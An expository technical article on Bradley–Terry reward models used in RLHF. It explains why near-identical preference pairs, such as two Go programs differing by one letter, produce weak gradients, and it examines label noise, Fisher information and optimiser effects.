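# Bradley–Terry reward models and near-identical preference pairs

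## Reward models, the Bradley–Terry loss and three kinds of similarity

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should reflect how good the response is. Developers of large language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, because people cannot grade the enormous number of answers that a language model produces during training. Developers instead collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them and use it to grade the remaining answers. Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers usually turn these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking competitors from the results of their matches.

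Reward models of this kind have trouble distinguishing responses that are almost the same. One wrong variable can make a program useless while changing almost none of its text, and the reward model may score it about the same as the correct program. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this problem to how training updates are calculated. Judging that claim requires knowing what the training computes and which of at least three meanings of "almost the same" applies.

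### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the early recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. It then trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model, called the policy at this stage, answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards higher-scoring ones. A simpler way to use the scores is to have the policy write several candidate answers and keep the one that scores best.

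Newer recipes run through many more rounds, and for tasks like mathematics they often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. Reward models are still used, however. The last stage of DeepSeek's recipe for its R1 model, for example, uses checkers for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A human annotator, or another language model with careful instructions, judges which response is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists several sources of rejected responses, namely the policy itself, an earlier version of it, a generator built to misbehave,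 and human writers. If every rejected response is plainly bad, the reward model may learn to favour refusals or tidy formatting and never learn to spot a subtle falsehood. Labels tend to get noisy, however, if the two responses are too alike. Labels are also judgements, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may prefer the longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

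The network has two parts. The backbone is a pretrained language model without its last layer, the one that would turn its internal state into a prediction of the next word. It converts the text into vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and each vector depends only on the text up to that point. The score head is a single linear layer that turns one of those vectors into a number:

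r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the backbone's final-layer vector at the last token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as still the standard design and notes that both training and use discard the outputs at every earlier token. A flaw in the middle of a long program can therefore affect the score only if the backbone carries some information about it into the last token's vector.

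### The Bradley–Terry probability and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor i a positive strength p_i, and the probability that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). A player with twice the strength of an opponent wins two matches in three on average. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

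Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so one writes each strength as e^r. Dividing top and bottom by the first competitor's term then gives

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a preference pair the competitors are the two responses, and the quantity inside the sigmoid is the reward gap:

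d = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

The model's probability for the recorded label is σ(d), so it depends only on the gap d between the two scores. Zhao gives a short proof that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score on the same prompt.

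Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise, the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one pair is

L = −log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d))

and for a dataset is the average over pairs. With a linear score head the constant b cancels, leaving d = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected). This is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between two vectors as input and "the chosen response wins" as the outcome every time. The one complication is that the backbone trains along with the score head, so the vectors move.

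The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(d)). Its size, 1 − σ(d), is called the error weight. It is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong outcome, and it measures the strength of the pair's training signal to widen the gap.

| Reward gap d | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Error weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
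| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions needed for a formula used in chess to describe people comparing answers. They assume that every response has a fixed true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response is σ of the difference in true utility. A normal distribution would give the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead, though Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

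Sun and colleagues also draw attention to a difference between the two uses that matters more here. Competitors in a league meet again and again. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, 130 models went through more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for the average model, and that is plenty to estimate one strength for each. In reward modelling the competitor is a single response to a single prompt, and it typically appears in one comparison. N responses then supply N/2 comparisons, while reliable estimation of N separate strengths takes a number that grows at least like N log N. (Rankings like InstructGPT's loosen this a little: each response meets between three and eight rivals, all on the same prompt.)

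Fitting a separate strength to every response would not work. If a response wins its only match, the likelihood keeps rising as its strength grows, so no finite estimate exists. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite estimates: however the competitors are split into two groups, each group must contain someone who has beaten a member of the other. A set of isolated pairs never meets this condition. Even a full ranking of nine responses fails, because the top response has never lost.

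A reward model can grade answers that no annotator has compared because it predicts scores from known features, as sports analysts do for a team that has yet to play. The features are the backbone's vectors, so a response's score depends on what its vector shares with those of other responses that won or lost. Two responses with the same vector therefore get the same score, and no label can change that unless the backbone changes.

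### Alike in wording, in representation or in quality

Xie and colleagues give a pair of Go programs that shows why the word "similar" must be used carefully. The prompt asks for a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number n that is greater than 1 and not prime. Both programs define a helper called `isPrime`, then run through every number j from 2 to n and keep the largest one that passes a test. In the chosen program, j passes if it divides n and `isPrime(j)` is true. The rejected program calls `isPrime(n)` instead, but is otherwise identical, character for character.

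Since the prompt rules out prime values of n, `isPrime(n)` is false on every pass, so the rejected program never updates its starting value and returns 1 for every permitted input. Given 13,195 (5 × 7 × 13 × 29), the correct program returns 29 and the rejected one returns 1. Both programs would return n for a prime n, so the bug shows up on exactly the inputs that the prompt allows. The pair comes from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, and a reward model that Xie and colleagues trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss got it wrong. They chose the pair because their own modified loss succeeds on it, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

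The two programs are alike in wording, with an edit distance of 1. Edit distance, the standard measure of this kind of similarity, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It depends only on the texts, so it is the same for every reward model.

Similarity in representation depends on both the texts and the backbone. The representation distance is the length of the vector h_chosen − h_rejected, taken at the final layer and the last token. It changes as the backbone trains, and a different backbone might place the same two programs much further apart. In the `isPrime` pair, every vector before the altered letter is identical, because each depends only on the text up to that point. Any difference at the final token must therefore start at that letter and carry through the few remaining lines. By the Cauchy–Schwarz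 inequality, the size of the reward gap d is at most the length of w times the representation distance. Two nearly identical vectors therefore get nearly identical scores, unless the weights in the score head are very large.

Two responses are similar in quality if they are about equally good for the person who asked. Nobody observes quality directly, and a preference label gives only the direction of the difference. For code, a set of tests comes close to settling how good each response is. The two `isPrime` programs differ in one letter, but the difference in their quality is about as large as it can get. If 99 annotators in 100 would choose the correct program, the corresponding reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6.

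Xie and colleagues observe that small representation distances often arise when responses are close in surface form or in meaning. Similar wording is a much poorer guide to quality than to representation. The same appendix has a pair of Go programs that turn grade averages into letters and differ only in the lowest grade, which is "E" in the correct program and "E+" in the faulty one. The edit distance is again 1, but the mistake affects only one average within the grading scale, 0.0.

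| | Almost equal quality | Very different quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost the same wording** | The correct prime-factor program, and a copy in which the variable `largest` has the name `best` | The correct program with `isPrime(j)`, and the faulty one with `isPrime(n)` |
| **Very different wording** | The correct program, and another correct one that finds the factor by repeated division | A refusal to answer a harmful request, and a response that complies with it |

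Here, a "near-identical pair" is two responses with almost the same wording or representation, whatever their difference in quality. A "near-tie" is a pair of almost equal true quality, whatever the wording. The renamed-variable pair is both, while the `isPrime` programs are near-identical but differ greatly in quality. The refusal and the compliant answer usually form an easy pair, one whose responses differ so visibly that the model soon ranks them correctly. Xie and colleagues warn against treating every close pair as an uninformative duplicate, because a small representation distance may mean either that there is little to learn or that the backbone has failed to represent a decisive difference.

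### Where the loss stands on all this

Edit distance does not appear in the Bradley–Terry loss. Representation distance affects the loss only through the gap d, and quality affects it only through the label that marks one response as chosen. Suppose that at the start of training the reward model gives equal scores to the two responses in the `isPrime` pair, and equal scores to the two in the refusal pair. Both gaps are zero, so each pair has a loss of 0.693 and an error weight of 0.5, even though one pair differs by a letter and the other differs almost entirely.

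Suppose that after some training the refusal pair has a gap of 4 and the `isPrime` pair is still at zero. Their error weights are 0.018 and 0.5, so the loss pushes about 28 times harder on the `isPrime` gap. If the score head has length 1 and the `isPrime` pair's representations are 0.1 apart, that gap must stay between −0.1 and 0.1, and the error weight stays between 0.475 and 0.525 as long as those two values don't change.

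The loss itself therefore does not neglect pairs that the model scores alike, so the weakness must come from somewhere else. One possible source is the labels, because the annotator's choice in a near-tie is close to random and the loss weights it just as heavily. Another is the step from the loss to the network's parameters, where the error weight is multiplied by how much a small change in the parameters can change the score gap.

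## Why near-identical pairs give a weak training signal

Training changes a reward gap only by changing the model's parameters, and for some pairs a given change in the parameters barely moves the gap. Explanations of the Bradley–Terry loss often cover only the error weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), for example, explains that gradients are largest for pairs whose responses get similar scores and vanish as the model becomes confident, so the loss concentrates on hard examples by itself. (Strictly, the error weight is larger still for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.) This account implies that the two `isPrime` programs should get plenty of training, since their error weight stays close to 0.5, but it leaves out how much their reward gap responds to changes in the parameters.

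### The gradient as a product of two factors

Let θ stand for all the trainable parameters: the score head's weights w and constant b, and the backbone's parameters φ. The loss for a pair depends on θ only through the reward gap d, so the chain rule gives

∇_θ L = −(1 − σ(d)) · ∇_θ d

The gradient ∇_θ d lists how fast the gap changes with each parameter. Gradient descent moves the parameters by −η∇_θ L, where η is the learning rate, so a pair's influence on a step depends on the norm (length) of its loss gradient. That norm is the error weight times the norm of ∇_θ d.

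At the score head, ∇_θ d is easy to find. The gap is d = w · v, where v = h_chosen − h_rejected is the pair's difference vector, and the rate of change of w · v with respect to w is just v. (The constant b gets no gradient.) Therefore

‖∇_w L‖ = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖v‖

and ‖v‖ is the representation distance. This result is exact. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, derive the same expression, and it has nothing to do with language models in particular. *ABC-Align* (2026) gives the squared version for a plain linear reward model, in which the input is a list of feature differences. In any logistic regression, an input made of small numbers produces a small gradient.

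Xie and colleagues treat the distance factor as a bias because they expect the size of an update to reflect how wrong the model's ranking is. One could also defend the factor as efficient, since gradient descent takes the direction that lowers the average loss fastest for a given amount of parameter movement, and moving w by a given amount has less effect on a pair whose vectors almost coincide. But this kind of efficiency ignores how much the model could learn from a pair, and it could learn a good deal from the `isPrime` pair.

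### Two pairs, one close and one far apart

The effect on the gap is more lopsided than the gradient norms suggest. Take two pairs that the model scores as ties, with representation distances of 0.5 and 5. Freeze the backbone, and train the score head on each pair separately with a learning rate of 0.1. Each pair has an error weight of 0.5, so the gradient norms are 0.25 and 2.5. One step moves w by η(1 − σ(d))v. Since the gap is w · v, it changes by

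Δd = η (1 − σ(d)) ‖v‖²

The distance counts twice, first in the size of the update to w and again when the new w multiplies v. A pair ten times further apart therefore gains a hundred times as much.

| | Distance 0.5 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm at the score head | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Change in the gap after one step | 0.0125 | 1.25 |
| Probability of the recorded label after one step | 0.503 | 0.777 |

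A higher learning rate does not correct the imbalance. At a rate of 10, the close pair would gain 1.25 in one step and the far pair 125.

The hard-example account eventually becomes correct. After eight steps, the far pair's gap is about 3.06 and its error weight has fallen to 0.045, so its gradient norm is 0.22. The close pair's norm is still 0.24, and its gradient is the stronger one from then on. By then, however, the model gives the far pair's label a probability of 0.955 and the close pair's label only 0.524. The close pair needs roughly 150 steps to reach the gap that the far pair reached in one.

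Real training rarely uses a pair for that many steps. Xie and colleagues trained for one pass over 80,000 pairs in batches of 256, so each pair contributed to only one of about 312 updates. If a close pair's contribution is tiny, any further learning of that preference has to come from other pairs with similar difference vectors.

### What the bound on the backbone proves

The score head has a few thousand weights, while the backbone has billions. Write J_chosen for the table of rates at which the entries of the chosen response's vector change with each backbone parameter (its Jacobian matrix), and J_rejected for the corresponding table of the rejected response. The backbone's part of the gradient is then

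∇_φ L = −(1 − σ(d)) · (J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀ w

The distance between the two representations does not appear in this formula. Hong and colleagues show that the loss pushes the two final-layer vectors in opposite directions, each with strength (1 − σ(d))‖w‖, however close together they are. Closeness weakens the signal only because the same parameters produce both vectors, so training cannot move them independently. A parameter change that raises the score of the correct `isPrime` program will usually raise the faulty program's score by nearly the same amount, so the two pushes almost cancel.

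To express this cancellation in terms of distance, Xie and colleagues assume a kind of smoothness, namely that the difference between the two Jacobians is at most a constant L times the representation distance. Combined with the exact result for the score head, this gives

‖∇_θ L‖ ≤ (1 − σ(d)) · k · ‖v‖, with k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²)

If the assumption holds, a pair's gradient must shrink to zero as its two vectors converge. The formula gives only a maximum, and the backbone's actual contribution may be smaller. The score head's part of the gradient sets a minimum, because the full gradient cannot be smaller than that part. The full norm is therefore between 1 and k times the product of error weight and distance. Xie and colleagues give no value for L. If k were above 10, the bound would allow the pair at distance 0.5 to have a larger gradient than the pair at distance 5.

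The assumption is also strong. It implies that if two texts have the same final vector, every change in the backbone changes both vectors identically, so no gradient step could separate them. This fails for a toy backbone with two parameters, a and b, that represents one response by the number a and the other by b. When a equals b, the distance between the responses is zero, but the reward gap still changes at rate w with a and −w with b. No finite L satisfies the assumption here, and a single gradient step separates the two responses.

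The toy model is an extreme case, because real backbones share nearly all their parameters between texts. When two responses have almost the same wording, like the `isPrime` programs, the network performs almost the same calculation twice, so it is reasonable to expect similar Jacobians. There is less reason to expect this when two responses are worded differently but their vectors happen to lie close together.

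### The measured gradients

Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between ‖∇_θ d‖, calculated over all parameters, and the representation distance across many pairs. It was 0.928 for Google's two-billion-parameter gemma-2b-it. For Meta's slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.682 at the beginning of reward-model training and 0.932 after some training. Distance therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation in the Llama model's ‖∇_θ d‖ at the beginning of training. Some positive correlation is expected because the score head's contribution to ‖∇_θ d‖ is the representation distance itself.

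In a second test, Xie and colleagues held the error weight roughly constant by sorting preference pairs into bins with nearly equal reward gaps. They then plotted gradient norm against distance. Within each bin, the norm rose with distance, which is good evidence that the error weight alone does not determine the size of an update.

They also compared the four categories of RewardBench: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning pairs, which include the `isPrime` programs, had the smallest average gradient norm and the smallest representation distance, while Safety and Chat pairs lay much further apart. The paper plots these comparisons without giving ratios between categories. The caption of one plot says that it shows representation distance, but the main text describes the quantity as ‖∇_θ d‖. If the main text is right, the plot rules out small errors as the reason for the weak gradients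 in Reasoning, but it does not test distance separately.

RewardBench is a test set, so its gradients are the ones its pairs would produce if the model trained on them. The same imbalance could arise in training data, however. Xie and colleagues found a wide spread of distances in both of their training sets throughout training.

### A ceiling on the reward gap

A small distance between two representations limits the size of the reward gap as well as how fast it grows, because the gap cannot exceed the norm of w times that distance. If w has norm 1, a pair at distance 0.5 has a gap of at most 0.5, so the model cannot give the pair's label a probability above about 0.62. At distance 5, the maximum is 0.993. A 99% preference for the correct `isPrime` program requires a gap of 4.6, so with the same norm, the two programs' vectors must be at least 4.6 apart.

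A larger head norm would raise the ceiling on the reward gap. In the worked example, the close pair can reach a gap of 1.25 only if the norm grows to at least 2.5. Hong and colleagues found no such growth when they trained reward models on backbones from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They chose random starting weights that gave the head a norm of about 1, and the average norm over four seeds was still near 1 at the end of training. They attribute this to the head's small gradient. Early in training, error weights are high, but distances are small because a pretrained language model's vectors are close together. By the time the distances have grown, the error weights have fallen. Most of the widening of gaps therefore has to come from the backbone moving the vectors apart.

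The ceiling also limits the error weight of a misranked pair. With a head of norm 1, this weight can reach 0.993 at distance 5 but only 0.62 at distance 0.5. If the model prefers the faulty `isPrime` program to the correct one, the error weight therefore stays well below 1 as long as their vectors are close together.

The model can still rank the pair correctly despite the low ceiling, because a gap of 0.01 puts the right program first just as a gap of 4 does. With unlimited training, close pairs would even have more influence on the head than distant ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this limit in a simplified case with a frozen backbone, responses one token long, and training pairs that some head can rank perfectly. It proves that gradient descent then drives the loss to zero, and that the direction of w approaches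 that of the shortest vector for which w · v is at least 1 on every training pair. A head of norm 0.2 can meet that condition for a pair at distance 5, but a pair at distance 0.5 requires a norm of at least 2. The closest pairs therefore tend to determine the head's final direction.

The weak signal is therefore a problem of limited training and of a reward head whose norm stays small. The theorem gives no estimate of how long the process takes, and the loss can approach zero only if the head's norm grows without limit, whereas Hong and colleagues measured norms near 1.

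### How one pair moves another

So far each pair has trained alone, but all pairs share one set of parameters. Razin and colleagues calculate how a step on one pair changes the score of any other response when the backbone is frozen. Applying their formula to both responses of another pair, and subtracting, gives the change in that pair's gap:

Δd_j = η (1 − σ(d_i)) · (v_i · v_j)

Here the model is updated on pair i, and v_i · v_j determines the effect on pair j. This inner product is the product of the two distances and the cosine of the angle between the difference vectors. If the vectors point in similar directions, training on one pair helps the other. If they point in opposing directions, it harms the other, and if they are at right angles, it has no effect on the other.

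When the updates from the tied pairs at distances 0.5 and 5 are added at the same learning rate, the close pair's own update raises its gap by 0.0125, and the far pair's update changes that gap by 0.125 times the cosine. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore enough to cancel the close pair's progress. At −0.3, the far pair's update lowers the close pair's gap by 0.0375, for a net change of −0.025, and the model begins to prefer the wrong response. The close pair's update also lowers the far pair's gap by 0.0375, but that is only 3% of the 1.25 increase from the far pair's own update.

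This interference can just as easily help. With a cosine of +0.3, the close pair's gap rises by 0.05, four times as much as it would alone. The effect depends largely on what the far-apart pairs have in common. If the longer answer usually wins in those pairs but the correct program in a close pair is the shorter one, the cosine may well be negative.

The effects of the other pairs in a batch add up. Suppose one close pair shares a batch with 255 far ones, all of them tied, and their difference vectors point in random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions. A typical cosine is then about 0.02, so a single far pair hardly affects the close one. Together, however, the far pairs typically move the close pair's gap about 3.6 times as much as its own update, up or down at random. These random effects average out over many batches, but the effect of a consistent preference for longer answers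 would not. Real vectors also vary along far fewer directions than random ones. For an eight-billion-parameter reward model, Hong and colleagues measured an effective rank of about 23 on the training data, meaning that its final-layer vectors vary mainly along a couple of dozen directions out of several thousand.

Razin and colleagues found experimental evidence that updates carry over between pairs in roughly this way. They took prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement, wrote four agreeing responses as chosen and four disagreeing responses as rejected, and trained reward models on backbones of about one billion parameters. The models then ranked paraphrases of these responses perfectly, despite the different wording. Training also changed the backbone, which adds terms to the formula that depend on the network's design, but these terms did not undo the predicted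 effect.

However, agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart, so the experiment shows helpful transfer but does not test whether far pairs override close ones. Xie and colleagues claim that the gradients of far-apart pairs overshadow those of close pairs, but they measured only the gradients' lengths and left their directions to future work. Direction matters because even a huge gradient from a far pair does no harm to a close pair if the two gradients are at right angles.

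*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a direct way to look for harmful influence. The method starts from a reward model that has learned to rely on surface cues, which predict the chosen response in its training set. It samples parameter settings near those of the trained model to estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on the parts of RM-Bench, a test set that targets fine-grained differences between responses. It then turns these estimates into a weight for each pair and retrains the model. Unlike a gradient norm, a method like this measures a pair's effect on held-out comparisons.

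### What Adam and other rescaling would change

Xie and colleagues trained their models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a momentum of 0.9. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step. It scales every pair's contribution equally, so it does not correct the imbalance. Most language-model training instead uses Adam, which rescales the gradient for each parameter. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second.

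Adam normalizes out the overall scale of the gradients, so it would take the same steps if every gradient in a run were ten times smaller. A dataset of only near-identical pairs would therefore train at a normal pace under Adam, while SGD would need a higher learning rate.

In a mixed dataset, Adam compensates less for small gradients because it rescales the batch's average gradient, after the pairs' contributions have been combined. At equal error, the close pair's contribution at the score head is still a tenth as long as the far pair's. Putting the close pairs in a separate batch wouldn't help much, because Adam's running average of squared gradients covers many batches, and large gradients from recent far-apart pairs would keep the step small.

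Adam rescales each parameter separately, which can help or hurt a close pair. On its first step, it moves every weight by the same amount regardless of gradient size, so only the sign of each gradient matters. Consider a score head with two weights and a batch of one far pair and one close pair, both tied, with difference vectors at right angles. The table gives the change in each gap after one step at learning rate η.

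| Far and close difference vectors | SGD: far, close | Adam: far, close |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 6.25η, 0.0625η | 5η, 0.5η |
| (3.54, 3.54) and (0.354, −0.354) | 6.25η, 0.0625η | 7.07η, 0 |

The distances and angles are the same in both rows, and SGD gives the same result for each. In the top row, the two pairs depend on different weights. Adam enlarges the movement in the weight that only the close pair uses, which reduces the far pair's advantage from a hundredfold to tenfold. In the bottom row, both pairs depend on both weights, so the far pair determines the sign of both movements and the close pair gains nothing.

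Only experiments can show which row a real backbone resembles, and Xie and colleagues report no run with Adam. The gradient decomposition holds for any optimiser, since it describes the gradient before the optimiser acts on it. The claim that close pairs get proportionally weak parameter updates and the hundredfold difference in the worked example are less general.

Their tests of two other kinds of rescaling bear indirectly on the question. One is gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole batch gradient whenever its norm passes a limit. Like Adam, it can even out steps between batches, but it doesn't change the pairs' shares within a batch. With gemma-2b-it trained on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data, clipping raised accuracy on the Reasoning category from 75.4% to 78.0%. Their own loss, which divides out the distance for each pair, reached 80.7%.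 Clipping achieved about half of that gain without rebalancing individual pairs, which would suggest that part of the problem lies in uneven steps between batches. The evidence for this is thin, however, because when they compared the ordinary loss with their own again, over five seeds on half as much data, the uncertainty in the Reasoning gain was about 2.1 points, nearly as large as the 2.6-point gain from clipping.

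Accuracy on Reasoning fell to 73.2% with layer normalisation, which brings each final-layer vector to a standard scale before the score head. Two vectors that point in almost the same direction stay almost identical after normalisation, so it doesn't enlarge the difference between the score head's inputs.

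## Near-ties, noisy labels and what they can teach

The calculations so far assumed that every recorded label was correct. But annotators make mistakes, and they have the most room for error on near-ties, where the two responses are about equally good. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's annotators. Yet if the Bradley–Terry model is right, near-ties also reveal the most about the size of a reward gap. Whether a reward model should train on them depends on both how noisy their labels are and how much they reveal.

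### How often the label is right

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of their paper on Bradley–Terry models, call a label correct if it names the response with the higher true utility. They assume that the probability of a correct label rises with the true utility gap Δr, and that it never falls below one half. Their experiments use a specific formula:

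P(correct label) = σ(β Δr)

Here β stands for the annotators' skill. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their error rate approaches zero. At β = 1 the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, and annotators get the order right 52.5% of the time for a gap of 0.1 and 98% of the time for a gap of 4.

The share of correct labels in a dataset therefore depends on how far apart its responses are. In the longer version of the paper, Sun and colleagues work out the case where the utilities of a model's responses to one prompt are normally distributed. The result depends only on β² times the variance of those utilities.

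| β² × variance | Correct labels, as printed | Correct labels, recalculated from the stated definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |

The columns differ by a factor of two in the variance. The gap between two independent responses has twice the variance of a single response. The paper's derivation includes this factor, but the printed percentages are right only if "variance" means the variance of the gap. In both columns, more than one label in ten is still wrong when the product of skill and variance is 10. Skill and variance count equally, so a developer can improve the labels by finding better annotators or by collecting responses that differ more in quality.

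OpenAI's agreement rate fits this range. Two annotators who are each right with probability p, independently of each other, agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. (If p varies from pair to pair, the average has to be somewhat lower.)

The formula ignores wording, so it predicts that the label for the two `isPrime` programs will almost certainly be correct. But an annotator who skims the code could easily miss the altered letter. Near-identical pairs can therefore have unreliable labels even when one response is much better than the other. The remedy for these pairs is a better way of checking, such as running both programs in the `isPrime` example.

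### The Fisher information of one comparison

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals, on average, about an unknown quantity. It is the expected squared slope of the observation's log-probability with respect to that quantity. If n independent observations each carry information I, the best estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(nI).

Let the unknown be a pair's reward gap d, and let y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the outcome is y log σ(d) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(d)), and its slope with respect to d is y − σ(d). The slope is 1 − σ(d) with probability σ(d), and −σ(d) with probability 1 − σ(d). Squaring and averaging gives

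I(d) = σ(d)(1 − σ(d))² + (1 − σ(d))σ(d)² = σ(d)(1 − σ(d))

The Fisher information that one vote provides about the reward gap d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where σ is the logistic function. It is largest at d = 0, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. With 100 votes on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20 at a tie, 0.31 at a gap of 2 and 0.75 at a gap of 4. The error grows because a single stray vote changes the estimate more when the pair is lopsided. Going from 50 wins in 100 to 51 raises the estimated gap by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70.

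Training a score head means estimating the weights w, and d is only a means to that end. Since d = w · v, where v is the pair's difference vector, the slope with respect to w is (y − σ(d))v, and the information becomes a matrix:

I(w) = σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) v vᵀ

The trace of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of its total size, is σ(d)(1 − σ(d))‖v‖², which again includes the squared representation distance, ‖v‖². *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies Fisher information to the last linear layer of a reward model to choose which pairs annotators should label.

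| Pair | Distance | Gap | Total information about w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, scored as a tie | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Far apart, scored as a tie | 5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Far apart, clear winner | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |

A far-apart pair whose outcome the model can predict with 98% confidence carries seven times as much information about w as a close pair whose outcome it considers a coin flip. Near-ties are therefore the most informative comparisons when the responses are equal in quality but clearly different in representation, but not when they are nearly identical.

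A close pair can still be necessary. The matrix v vᵀ carries information about w only in the direction of v, so if no other pair in the dataset differs in that direction, the close pair is the only evidence available. Distance also doesn't affect how precisely votes measure the pair's own gap. With 100 votes, the gap is known to within about 0.2 whether the distance is 0.5 or 5. At the smaller distance, the error in w along v is ten times as large, but each unit of that error changes the gap only a tenth as much. A single pass of gradient descent can therefore make poor use of a close pair even when the data about it are adequate.

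### Measuring a gap and naming the winner

Votes on near-ties are good evidence that two responses are about equal but poor evidence of which is better. Fisher information measures how precisely votes can estimate the size of the gap, while a label only has to get the sign right to be correct. If the true gap is 0.1, a hundred votes are enough to rule out a gap of 1, but the majority will pick the better response only about 69% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take roughly 1,100 votes. At a gap of 2, a majority of three votes is right 96% of the time.

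This resolves the puzzle only if each pair has many labels, and most preference datasets have one. The remaining evidence has to come from other pairs with similar difference vectors. If thousands of near-ties differ mainly in tone, the way their labels split shows how much tone matters to annotators, even though no single label can be trusted. If the backbone doesn't represent a feature that these pairs share, the reward model can't combine their labels in this way.

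The same distinction explains why Sun and colleagues seem to give contradictory advice. They first recommend comparing responses that are close in reward. Their theorem bounds the error in the estimated preference probability, and converting that into an error in the reward gap means dividing by p(1 − p), the Fisher information again. An error of one percentage point in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the gap at a tie and 0.57 at a gap of 4. Later they recommend comparing responses far apart in reward, for instance by pairing answers to different prompts, because annotators then label more pairs correctly. The first recommendation suits someone who has enough comparisons to estimate probabilities accurately and wants to know how large the gaps are. The second suits someone who has a limited number of pairs, each labelled once, and mainly needs the right order, which is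 all that picking the best of several answers requires.

Sun and colleagues ran their experiments under a limited budget. A gold reward model, standing in for true human preference, scored ten responses to each prompt, and simulated annotators with β = 1 labelled 40,000 pairs. Reward models trained on pairs of the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt often failed to pick out better answers, a weakness the researchers did not find to a comparable degree when they paired the highest-ranked response with the lowest. The reward models were small networks trained on fixed vectors from a two-billion-parameter language model, so they could not learn new features for telling similar responses apart. Training the full language model might work better.

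They also report that randomly drawn pairs had average gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, and infer that ordinary preference data has the same problem. This is surprising because, for ten draws from a normal distribution, two random draws are on average more than four times as far apart as the two middle ones. The gold rewards may be far from normal, but the inference needs checking on other data.

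Both recommendations assume that annotators err at random around the true quality. Suppose they also favour the longer response, as if it had an extra 0.5 of utility. A shorter response that is better by 4 still wins 97% of the time instead of 98%, but one that is better by only 0.1 loses 60% of the time. A large set of near-ties would then give a very precise estimate of the annotators' preference for length. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports another problem, that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up spurious cues such as text format.

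### A forced choice between equals

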